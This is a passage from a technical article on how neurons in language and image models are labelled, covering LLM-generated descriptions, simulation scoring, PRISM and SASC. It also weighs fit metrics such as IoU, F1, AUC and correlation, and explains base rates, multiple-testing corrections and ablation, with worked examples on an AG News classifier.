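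They also tested whether the described neurons affect the output. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with the right year. The researchers ran the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, copied the chosen neurons' activations into the 2023 run, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs and locations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, with a small advantage for numbers. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept worked far better, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered. Even with this better selection, they had to change hundreds of neurons to get the effect, and they found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

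### Higher scores from later systems

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each. They marked the strongly activating tokens within the text because the list of tokens and numbers had proved hard for the explaining model to use. They also described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, has strongly negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive ones on phrases like "east coast". For each sign, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest simulation score.

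These descriptions averaged 0.61 on new texts for 100 neurons. Descriptions by a human expert, who was one of the authors and could revise each one against the simulator, averaged 0.55. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151 for the GPT-2 XL descriptions.

Much of that difference may come from the scoring. The 0.61 was obtained with a simulator fine-tuned for this task. When the researchers used an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B with the older prompt, the same automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The more reliable result is that the automatic descriptions scored higher than the human ones with both simulators. Each score depends on the simulator as well as the description, so 0.61 and 0.151 are not on the same scale.

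All these scores concern what activates a neuron, but the neuron's effect on the output can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component that activates on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a description based only on activating texts would miss the effect on the output.

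Two methods describe a component by its effect on the model's output. One multiplies the component's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score the next token, and takes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other holds the component at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then ran two tests. In the first, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary descriptions from top-activating texts passed 85.6% of the time, and Choi and colleagues' descriptions passed 89.8% of the time. The test is lenient, since a worthless description would pass about half the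 time. In the second test, the researchers amplified the component while the model wrote, and a language model had to use the description to pick out the resulting texts from three sets. Accuracy for feed-forward components reached only 45–50%, compared with a third for random choice. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best, though Choi and colleagues' descriptions stayed ahead on the first test.

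A more recent system, *ADAG* (2026), uses one prompt for the texts that activate a neuron and another for the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to both dates and legal language, a single description will either leave one out or be so broad that it fits almost anything. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore give every neuron five descriptions. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

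1. Rank text excerpts of 512 tokens by the neuron's mean activation, and draw 1,000 of them from the top 1%, spread evenly over that range.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and group the vectors into five clusters.
3. Have a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) describe what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.

PRISM rates a neuron as more polysemantic the more its five descriptions differ. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which earlier work had listed as possibly responding to a single concept, got descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Another neuron got the description "units of time" for almost every cluster.

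This measure has a weakness, because the clusters group whole excerpts by content. If a neuron responds to commas, its top excerpts could fall into clusters about cooking, football and law, and the descriptions might name those topics instead of commas. PRISM marks the most activating tokens to prevent this, but that works only if the language model uses the marks. In a small check against human judgment, one author labelled the clusters of six neurons and rated how varied they were, and the ratings agreed well with the scores.

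Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write texts for it, then comparing the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on control texts. Their measure, AUC, is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than the control text. It can be calculated from the Mann-Whitney test's $U$. Neuron 52 in the AG News study, with $U = 30$ out of 100 pairs, has an AUC of $1 - 30/100 = 0.70$.

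| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 |
| Bills and colleagues, one per neuron | 0.64 |
| Descriptions of other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| Descriptions of other neurons, mean of five | 0.52 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the 0.85, the score for the best of a neuron's five PRISM descriptions. The fair comparison is with the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons, which scores 0.65 because there are five chances to score well. The fair comparison for the mean PRISM score, 0.65, is the borrowed descriptions' mean of 0.52. Both comparisons show that the descriptions contain real information about their neurons. But a typical PRISM description scores about the same as the single one from Bills and colleagues, so these results don't show that it is better. The mean is a reasonable standard here, because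 a neuron that really responds to five concepts should respond to texts about each of them.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the mean was 0.52, close to a coin toss, and the best of five averaged 0.71.

### From tokens to whole documents

When a neuron belongs to a general language model, the explaining model is given an activation for each token, such as 8 for "software" and 0 for "hospitals". For a neuron in the last dense layer of a news classifier, it is given only one activation per article. Anything the 20 articles with the highest activations have in common could then be the label, including their length, style or category.

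Having only one activation per document also leaves much less data for scoring. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens, which gives over 2,000 pairs of actual and simulated activations, whereas 25 documents give 25 pairs. With so few pairs, the correlation for a worthless description varies by about 0.2 by chance, and the best of 25 worthless descriptions would score roughly 0.4. Keeping the best of many candidates worked well for Choi and colleagues, but here it needs several hundred documents, and a fresh set of documents for the final score.

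It is also hard to tell a topic from its whole category here, as it was with the Iraq and Gaza neurons. Five random comparison articles from AG News include only about one from Sci/Tech, which is too few to tell "software" from "technology news". A researcher who wants a narrower label should therefore show the language model some articles from the same category that barely activate the neuron.

One can recover some information about individual words by applying LIME or SHAP to the neuron's activation instead of the class probability.

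SASC (Summarize and Score), a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, needs only a function that turns a text into a number. It runs short word sequences through the function and has a language model summarise the ones with the highest values. The language model then writes new texts that fit the summary. The summary's score is the difference, in standard deviations, between the function's mean value on these texts and on unrelated ones. To test SASC, the researchers built functions with a known meaning, such as one that measures how close a text is to the phrase "contains sarcasm". SASC found the right description for 88% of them, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the available word sequences. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the choice of sequences inflated these figures, because the sequences came from the same dataset as the known descriptions.

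SASC could label neurons in an LSTM, a convolutional network or a transformer without changes, so it is the most portable method in this group. But its short fragments, like the repeated phrases of Na and colleagues, differ from the texts a news classifier is trained on.

### Open descriptions and fixed lists

The main advantage of open descriptions is that they can cover concepts missing from a fixed list. Choi and colleagues print five descriptions for one Llama neuron. The best, which scored 0.86, lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", a pattern that has no entry in WordNet or Wikipedia. A researcher could add letter patterns to a fixed list, but only after thinking of them. However, OpenAI points out that a neuron may represent something that people have no words for, and Huang and colleagues note that language models are unreliable at judging spelling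 because they read tokens rather than letters.

The drawback is that descriptions written by a language model are often vague. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves unclear whether pasta counts. Another is about sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", and doesn't specify whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Such descriptions are hard to refute because the tester has to decide what they cover before counting any errors. With a fixed list of concepts, the annotations already define what each label covers. The labels can still be bad, as "space, attribute" was, but two researchers who test the same label on the same annotated texts will get the same result.

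Open descriptions are also harder to reproduce. The same procedure produced the other four descriptions of the "LAB" neuron, which scored between 0.01 and 0.28. One of them was about stability and reliability, presumably because of words like "stable". Feldhus and Kopf warn that the result depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes the description. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating language models, prints its descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B neurons next to those from the method of Choi and colleagues. For one neuron, the older method gives certain U.S. names, while NeuronScope gives towns and cities anywhere in the world, in any language. A single sentence containing "Nairobi" would show which is right, since the neuron should respond to that word only if NeuronScope's description is correct.

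Counting texts, by contrast, always gives the same label for the same network and texts. Das and colleagues would get "software, code, internet" for neuron 55 again if they reran their procedure, although using different articles could change the label.

Finally, a language model that explains or simulates a neuron is a network that nobody fully understands, so its output is harder to check than an intersection over union, which anyone can check by hand. A high simulation score may reflect a good description or, as Feldhus and Kopf put it, the simulator's skill at matching patterns. Choi and colleagues raise a related worry that their fine-tuned simulator could learn to use cues in a description that mean nothing to a human reader. It is somewhat reassuring that Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. Measuring the neuron's real activations on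 new texts removes the need for a simulator, but a language model usually still writes those texts.

Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, whose meaning is not open to interpretation. A researcher can get some of that precision by using the language model only to propose a label and having people decide which texts fit it. For example, if the proposed label for one of the AG News neurons is "violence in Iraq, but not football", two people could mark a few hundred World and Sports articles as fitting the label or not, without seeing the activations. Their disagreements would show how vague the label is, and the marked articles would be a small fixed list for testing it.

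## Measuring whether a label fits a neuron

Suppose two people have marked whether each of a few hundred articles fits the label "violence in Iraq, but not football". A researcher still has to compare these marks with the neuron's activations, and some common measures of fit give high scores to bad labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fit the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one scheme and test 18 such measures.

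### Two vectors and a score

The scheme uses a score to compare two vectors. The activation vector $a$ holds the neuron's activation on each of $N$ texts. The concept vector $c$ holds a 1 for each text that contains the concept, a 0 for each text that doesn't, and a number in between if the raters disagree. Simulation scoring also fits the scheme, with the simulated activations as the concept vector.

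Evaluations can therefore differ in which score they use, where the concept vector comes from (human raters, an annotated dataset, a model, or texts generated to contain the concept), whether they compare tokens or whole texts, and which texts they use. Oikarinen and colleagues add that evaluations should not reuse the texts that produced the label.

Many scores need a cut-off that divides the texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Let $A$ be the number of texts that activate the neuron, $C$ the number that contain the concept, and $B$ the number that do both.

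| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target activation rate | $B/C$ | share of texts with the concept that activate the neuron |
| Non-target activation rate | $(A-B)/(N-C)$ | share of texts without the concept that activate the neuron |
| Concept share | $B/A$ | share of activating texts that contain the concept |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $B/(A+C-B)$ | overlap as a share of all texts that do at least one |
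| F1 | $2B/(A+C)$ | harmonic mean of target activation rate and concept share |

IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because $\mathrm{F1} = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$.

Correlation and AUC work on the activations themselves. The correlation has the same formula as in simulation scoring, with $c_i$ in place of the simulated activation. AUC compares every text $i$ that contains the concept with every text $j$ that doesn't:

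$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The word "recall" has two meanings in this literature. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active, so their recall is the concept share, the share of activating texts that the label covers. Dalal and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so their recall is the target activation rate. "Precision" changes meaning in the same way. Both usages are correct, so a recall of 95% for a "software" neuron could mean either that the neuron responds to 95% of software texts or that 95% of the texts it responds to are about software.

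### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three only, so the right label is "pet". They calculate the concept share, target activation rate and IoU for four labels, and F1 and AUC follow from the same images:

| Label | Concept share | Target activation rate | IoU | F1 | AUC |
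|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

The label "animal" is too broad, but its concept share is perfect because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow, but both have a perfect target activation rate because every image of a dog or cat activates the neuron. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. AUC is undefined for "animal" because every image shows an animal.

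The AG News study confirmed labels by their target activation rate, so narrow labels can pass. If a neuron responds to all World news, "Iraq" passes as easily as "dog" does here. Another common practice is to show people a neuron's top texts and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only the concept share, so it is biased towards broad labels, and "news" would score very well.

### Removing and adding labels

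Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two tests of a measure. Both tests start with a neuron and its correct concept vector, then alter the vector. A sound measure should give the altered vector a lower score. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by changing each 1 in the vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1 until about twice as many texts count as containing the concept.

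Each measure is put on a scale from 0 to 1, and its result on a test is the share of neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if, in both tests, this share is above 90% on average over eight sets of real neurons and also above 90% for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

Six of the eight sets come from image models and two from language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. For the language models, the researchers used 204,800 tokens of web text and the final-layer neurons that predict the 500 most common tokens. The correct concept for each of these neurons is the token it predicts, so the text itself supplies the concept vector. The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell:

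| Measure | Missing labels, all sets | Extra labels, all sets | Missing labels, GPT-2 XL | Extra labels, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Target activation rate | 46% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 2% | 17% |
| AUC, as defined above | 53% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Correlation on top and random texts | 88% | 60% | 75% | 51% |
| **Correlation** | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
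| **Cosine similarity** | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| **AUPRC** | 96% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| **F1** | 94% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| **IoU** | 94% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Of the 18 measures, only the five in bold pass. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is close to the average precision that Suau and colleagues used, but with the roles of concept and neuron exchanged. It ranks texts by how well they fit the concept and checks how many of the top ones activate the neuron. Suau and colleagues' version is a borderline case, because when half the texts contain the concept, doubling the positive labels marks every text as containing it, and average precision is then perfect by definition.

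Most failures come from rare concepts. Accuracy, the share of texts on which neuron and label agree, is the simplest example. If a neuron is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of the texts and matches its concept perfectly, removing the concept label from half of those texts lowers accuracy by $\gamma/2$. For a concept found in one text out of a thousand, accuracy falls by only 0.0005, because nearly all texts have neither the concept nor an activation. The same change lowers F1 by a third, however rare the concept is.

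Correlation passes on evenly sampled texts but fails when half the sample is the texts that activate the neuron most, which is how Bills and colleagues sampled. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation of why descriptions with many errors can score highly.

The metrics that pass these tests do so on average, not for every neuron. For the final layer of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test, and AUPRC fell for 84%. The results were nearly the same when the researchers used broader and narrower categories from WordNet instead of random changes to a concept vector, which might seem a poor imitation of labels like "animal". The language results cover only neurons that predict a single token, not hidden neurons that respond to whole documents. The simulated results should also apply to those hidden neurons, since these results depend only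 on how often the concept occurs.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also took units whose meaning they knew, mostly in final layers, scored each against many labels, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and the concept share 0.67. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity's result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the others stayed the same. A constant shift carries no information, so correlation is the better choice.

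Another advantage of correlation over IoU and F1 is that its chance value is always 0, which makes correlations easier to compare between common and rare concepts. For example, the formula that fits 95% of sentence pairs and the unrelated neuron that is active on 60% of them have an IoU of 0.58 but a correlation of 0.

### What the Mann-Whitney test measures

In the AG News study, the Mann-Whitney test's $U$ counts the pairs that go against the label. AUC counts the pairs that support it, so

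$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}$$

Some authors define $U$ in the opposite direction, and then AUC is $U/(n_1n_2)$. Either way, the Mann-Whitney statistic is AUC on a different scale, so it has the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version of AUC "inverse AUC". Their "AUC" splits the texts by whether they activate the neuron and has the opposite bias, towards broad labels.

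Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for all 1,900 World texts in the AG News test set and 0 for the other 5,700. Suppose also, as before, that 300 texts mention Iraq, all of them World texts. The label "World news" scores 1 on every measure in the table below.

| Score for the label "Iraq" | Value |
|---|---|
| Target activation rate | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.89 |
| Correlation | 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.27 |
| IoU | 0.16 |

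The label misses 1,600 of the 1,900 texts that activate the neuron, yet its AUC is 0.89. If all non-target texts come from the other three categories, as the printed GPT-4 sentences seem to do, the AUC rises to 1. The bias is worse for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 76 of the 7,600 texts and the label covers half of these, the AUC is 0.997 and the IoU is 0.5.

The test also produces a $p$-value, which depends on the number of texts as well as on the separation, so a label can pass even when the separation is weak. The image neuron 18, for example, passed with the labels "slope", "dining" and "Outdoor Scenery". For "slope", Dalal and colleagues report $z = -2.03$ and $p = 0.02$, from 35 target images and, by their counts, 678 others. This $z$-score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, which means that an image of a slope activates the neuron more strongly than another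 image in about six pairs out of ten, compared with five for a label unrelated to the neuron's activation. With thousands of texts, even an AUC of 0.52 could be significant, so researchers should report AUC or a correlation next to the $p$-value.

### Rare concepts and false detections

Someone who uses a labelled neuron usually knows that it is active and wants to know whether the text contains the concept. That is the concept share. It depends on the target activation rate $t$, the non-target activation rate $f$ and the prevalence $\pi$, which is the share of all texts that contain the concept. By Bayes' rule,

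$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Neuron 55, labelled "software, code, internet", had reported rates of 90% and 20%. These rates may be faulty, but they serve for an illustration. Here is what they would imply for 7,600 articles:

| | Concept in 2% of articles | Concept in 25% of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with the concept | 152 | 1,900 |
| Of these, active | 137 | 1,710 |
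| Articles without the concept | 7,448 | 5,700 |
| Of these, active | 1,490 | 1,140 |
| Concept share | 137/1,627 = 8% | 1,710/2,850 = 60% |

The neuron and its two rates are the same in both columns. A test with ten target and ten non-target sentences has an artificial prevalence of 50%. The concept share would then be 82%, which makes the neuron look far more reliable than it would be in use.

If a concept appears in 2% of articles, the non-target rate must be below 1.8% for even half of the detections to be right. Ten non-target sentences are too few to show this, because a neuron with a true rate of 25% has a 6% chance of staying inactive on all ten. Ruling out a rate above 1.8% with 95% confidence would take over 160 non-target texts, none of which activate the neuron.

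### Error margins and pairs of neurons

Dalal and colleagues measured non-target activation rates, which they call error margins, for their image network at four cut-offs. For each neuron, they considered the three best labels from concept induction and kept those with a target activation rate above 80%. They also counted how often several neurons with related labels were active at once. They did not try all groups of neurons, because 64 neurons form $2^{64}$ groups.

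The table gives the share of non-target web images that exceeded each cut-off, as a percentage of the neuron's maximum activation:

| Label and neurons | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation, neuron 43 | 85% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| pillow, neuron 3 | 61% | 28% | 7% | 1.0% |
| pillow, neuron 50 | 67% | 24% | 4% | 0.5% |
| pillow, neurons 3 and 50 together | 46% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
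| skyscraper, neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | 13% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |

The first column reproduces most of the percentages that captions elsewhere in the article wrongly describe as activations above 80% of the maximum.

Requiring both pillow neurons to activate cuts the error at the 20% cut-off to 10%, from 28% or 24% for each neuron alone. If the two neurons' errors were independent, the rate would be about 7% ($0.28 \times 0.24$), so their errors overlap more than chance predicts. At the lowest cut-off, requiring both misses few extra pillow images, since 98% activate both neurons and 98% and 99% activate each alone. Skyscraper detection misses more, because only 81% of skyscraper images activate all four neurons. The article gives target rates only for activation above zero, so the share of target images missed at higher cut-offs is unknown. A neuron that almost never exceeds 60%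 of its maximum on non-target images may seldom do so on target images either.

Pairs would help much less in the AG News network if its neurons respond to categories. An article about Indonesia that activates one World neuron labelled "Iraq" would then also activate the other six, so requiring all seven to activate would remove hardly any errors.

Dalal and colleagues also make the base-rate mistake. For "buffet", they report that 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the neuron above the 20% cut-off, and conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But how often a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. At most 84% of buffet images pass this cut-off, since that is the reported share that activate the neuron at all. If 2% of images showed a buffet, at least 88% of the detections would be wrong.

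To check whether the error margins hold on other images, the researchers took 1,050 random images from ADE20K, the annotated collection that had supplied the network's training images. Its annotations were too incomplete, so they had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers mark which listed concepts each image showed, with five workers per batch of 30 images. They then compared the non-target rates on these images with those on the web images.

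They report that the rates were generally lower on the annotated images, so the margins hold. At the 20% cut-off, the rate fell for 28 of the 33 concepts, but it rose from 12% to 26% for "buffet" and from 7% to 16% for "cross_walk". At the 60% cut-off, the rate rose for 18 of the 33, although most of these rates stayed below 3%.

The statistical support is weaker than it looks. Dalal and colleagues ran 132 Mann-Whitney tests (33 concepts at four cut-offs) and found 72 significant differences. They took these as confirmations, but at the 60% cut-off 23 differences were significant and only 15 rates fell, so at least eight of the 23 concern concepts whose rate rose. They then applied another test and found a clear overall decrease ($p < 0.000001$), but they included only the significant cases, which left out the concepts with no clear difference.

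The annotation is the most useful part of the study for text. Having several people mark a few hundred articles would make it possible to measure the AG News neurons' non-target rate on real news and the prevalence needed for the base-rate formula.

### Generated test data

Marking texts is slow, and a rare concept may hardly occur in them. Das and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to generate texts that contain the concept. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for images, *CoSy*, and checked it more thoroughly. They generate pictures of the label with a text-to-image model, then use AUC to compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs.

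They first tried this on output neurons, whose meaning is known. For 50 classes in each of four image networks, they generated 50 images per class and compared them with real photographs of the same class. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The mean AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct label and between 0.44 and 0.49 with random labels.

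The random labels matter here because the target images are generated and the control images are not. If a neuron responded to some quirk of generated images, every label would score above 0.5, and a researcher who looked only at the proposed labels would think they were all good. Das and colleagues avoid this problem because GPT-4 wrote both their target and non-target sentences.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage in this comparison because it picks labels by their AUC. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. Its low scores may partly reflect the image generator, since some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to draw. It would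 be similarly hard to generate text for the label "space, attribute" with a language model.

As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, generated data also leaves the concept vector with missing labels. Only the generated items are marked as containing the concept, although some control items may contain it too. Better generation cannot solve this problem. Correlation or IoU would give a good neuron label a lower score because of the unmarked control items. AUC suits such data because missing labels hardly affect it, but for the same reason it cannot show that a neuron label is too narrow.

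They suggest also measuring what share of the real texts that activate a neuron contain the concept, and reporting F1, as Huang and colleagues did. For a World neuron labelled "Iraq", nearly all generated sentences about Iraq would activate the neuron, but few of the real articles that activate it would be about Iraq, so F1 would be low.

Generated sentences can also differ from news items in length, vocabulary and style. If GPT-4's single sentences produce weaker activations than articles do, few will reach 80% of the neuron's maximum on articles, and a correct label will fail. If they are unusually clear examples of their topic, as sentences written to order tend to be, the rates will be higher than on real news. A researcher could easily adapt Kopf and colleagues' check on output neurons by having GPT-4 write items for each of the four AG News categories and comparing their category scores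 and hidden activations with those for real articles of the same category. CoSy covers only images, so its results don't show whether the method works for text.

### Marking real articles at lower cost

Most articles don't contain a given concept, so marking a random sample wastes effort. It is more efficient to mark a larger share of the articles that activate the neuron, but the researcher must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 400 of the 7,600 articles activate a neuron. Two people mark 100 of these and find that 60 fit the label. They also mark 300 of the other 7,200 and find that 6 fit.

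Each marked active article represents 4 articles and each marked inactive one represents 24, so an estimated 240 active and 144 inactive articles fit the label. The target activation rate is therefore 240/384, or 62.5%, compared with 60/66, or 91%, without this correction. The concept share is 60%, F1 is 0.61 and IoU is 0.44. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this kind of correction also fixes the failure of correlation on top and random texts. The estimate of 144 rests on only six articles, so in practice the inactive sample should be larger.

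### Comparing with random labels

A label's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a label that should not fit. The simplest baseline, which the PRISM study used, gives each neuron the label of another neuron. In the AG News network, a random swap will often give an Iraq neuron the label of another Iraq neuron, so the researcher should draw only from labels that differ in meaning from the neuron's own.

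Comparing the label "Iraq" with "software" is an easy test, since almost any World neuron will respond more to Iraq. A label from the same category, such as "Indonesia" or "European elections", is a harder test. If it scores as well as "Iraq", the original label is too narrow. The baseline label should also be about as common as the original, because the chance values of IoU and F1 depend on how often a concept occurs.

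### Testing many neurons and many labels

Labelling a whole layer means running many tests. If none of the 53 labels in the AG News study was related to its neuron, testing each at a cut-off of 0.05 would still give two or three significant results on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 93%.

The choice of correction depends on how serious a mistake would be. The strict Bonferroni correction is suitable when someone will act on every label, while Benjamini-Hochberg is usually enough for a survey of a layer. To apply Benjamini-Hochberg to $m$ tests, one sorts the $p$-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its position in the list, and accepts the labels for that $p$-value and all those before it.

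For the 20 image labels from concept induction, Dalal and colleagues report 17 $p$-values below 0.00001 and three larger ones, 0.0049, 0.0209 and 0.0995. Bonferroni's cut-off is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, so 17 labels are significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the cut-offs for the three largest $p$-values are 0.045, 0.0475 and 0.05, so 19 labels are significant. The two labels that are significant only under Benjamini-Hochberg are "slope" and "footboard, chain".

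Searching through many labels for each neuron is a larger source of false positives. With 2,000 candidate words and 53 neurons, there are 106,000 possible pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a $p$-value below 0.0000005. A test on ten target and ten non-target sentences cannot reach that threshold, because even complete separation gives a $p$-value of 0.00001. If the researcher chooses each label on one set of texts and tests only that label on new texts, as Das and colleagues did, the correction needs to cover only 53 tests.

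Counting significant results can overstate a method's success when neurons behave alike. If the seven Iraq and Gaza neurons have nearly the same activations, their seven significant results are little more than one result repeated. The Bonferroni correction is still valid in such cases, though it may be too strict. But no correction can make the seven results independent evidence that the method works. Reporting the number of distinct labels, as Dalal and colleagues do for images, gives a fairer count.

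## Whether a labelled neuron affects the classification

As in the toy network at the beginning, a label can fit a neuron's activations without describing its effect on the decision. In text generation, for example, *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary from AI-generated text, but removing these neurons often improved the literary quality of the model's output.

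### The last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, one can calculate a neuron's effect exactly, because each class score is a weighted sum of the activations:

$$z_k = c_k + \sum_j V_{kj}\,h_j$$

Neuron $j$ therefore contributes $V_{kj}h_j$, its outgoing weight times its activation, to the score of class $k$. In the toy network, neuron 1 contributes $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ to the software headline's Sci/Tech score.

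But adding the same amount to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the category. What matters is the neuron's contribution to the lead of class $k$ over a rival $l$:

$$h_j\,(V_{kj} - V_{lj})$$

Suppose an article about a chipmaker's quarterly results gets scores of 4 for Sci/Tech, 2 for Business, −4 for World and −5 for Sports. Here are two of the network's neurons, with invented numbers:

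| | Neuron A, "companies" | Neuron B, "microchips" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Weight to Sci/Tech | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Weight to Business | 0.40 | −1.5 |
| Weight to World and to Sports | −0.1 | 0 |
| Contribution to Sci/Tech's lead over Business | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Probability of Sci/Tech with the neuron | 88% | 88% |
| Probability of Sci/Tech without it | 87% | 40% |

Neuron A is strongly active, but it adds almost the same amount to the Sci/Tech score (2.1) as to the Business score (2.0). It therefore hardly affects the choice between these two likely categories, though it helps to rule out World and Sports, which had much lower scores anyway. Neuron B is only weakly active, but without it the classifier would label the article Business.

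Das and colleagues claim that the concepts influence the output of their AG News network. The outgoing weights and recorded activations would be enough to check this.

Neurons' contributions add up, so removing several neurons can change the classification even when removing any one of them does not. If World leads by 3 and each of the seven Iraq and Gaza neurons contributes 1 to that lead, removing one leaves World ahead by 2, and the category stays the same. Removing all seven puts World behind by 4. Researchers should therefore also test neurons with similar labels as a group, or they may conclude that none of them matters.

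### Earlier layers

The formula fails in earlier layers because later layers do more than add up their inputs. Suppose two neurons, each with an activation of 2, feed a ReLU neuron that computes $\max(0,\,a+b-3)$. Its output is 1. Removing either input reduces the output to 0, so each input seems to account for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2. In an LSTM, a neuron's value at one word also changes the gates at later words. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) points out that later layers can also discard directions that are not useful for the classification.

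Conductance, from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), estimates how much a hidden neuron contributes to the classification. It changes the input gradually from a blank baseline to the actual text and adds up the part of the output's change that passes through the neuron. Across about 4,000 examples, almost every filter in a 256-filter sentiment network contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Unlike ablation, conductance needs gradients.

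### Ablation and its traps

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value $r$ that doesn't depend on the text, and then runs the rest of the network. In the last hidden layer, this changes the score of class $k$ by $V_{kj}(r - h_j)$. In earlier layers, the only way to find out is to run the network. There are three common choices of $r$:

- **Zero.** This is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is silent on most texts. For a neuron that always gives between 10 and 12, it is a value that later layers have never received, and any damage may come from that.
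- **The mean.** The neuron's average activation keeps such a baseline in place. But a neuron that gives 0 on nine texts out of ten and 5 on the tenth has a mean of 0.5, which it never produces.
- **A resampled value.** The researcher copies the activation from another, randomly chosen text and averages the results over many draws. Each value is real, but the combination may not be, for example when a "football" neuron is active in the middle of an article about software.

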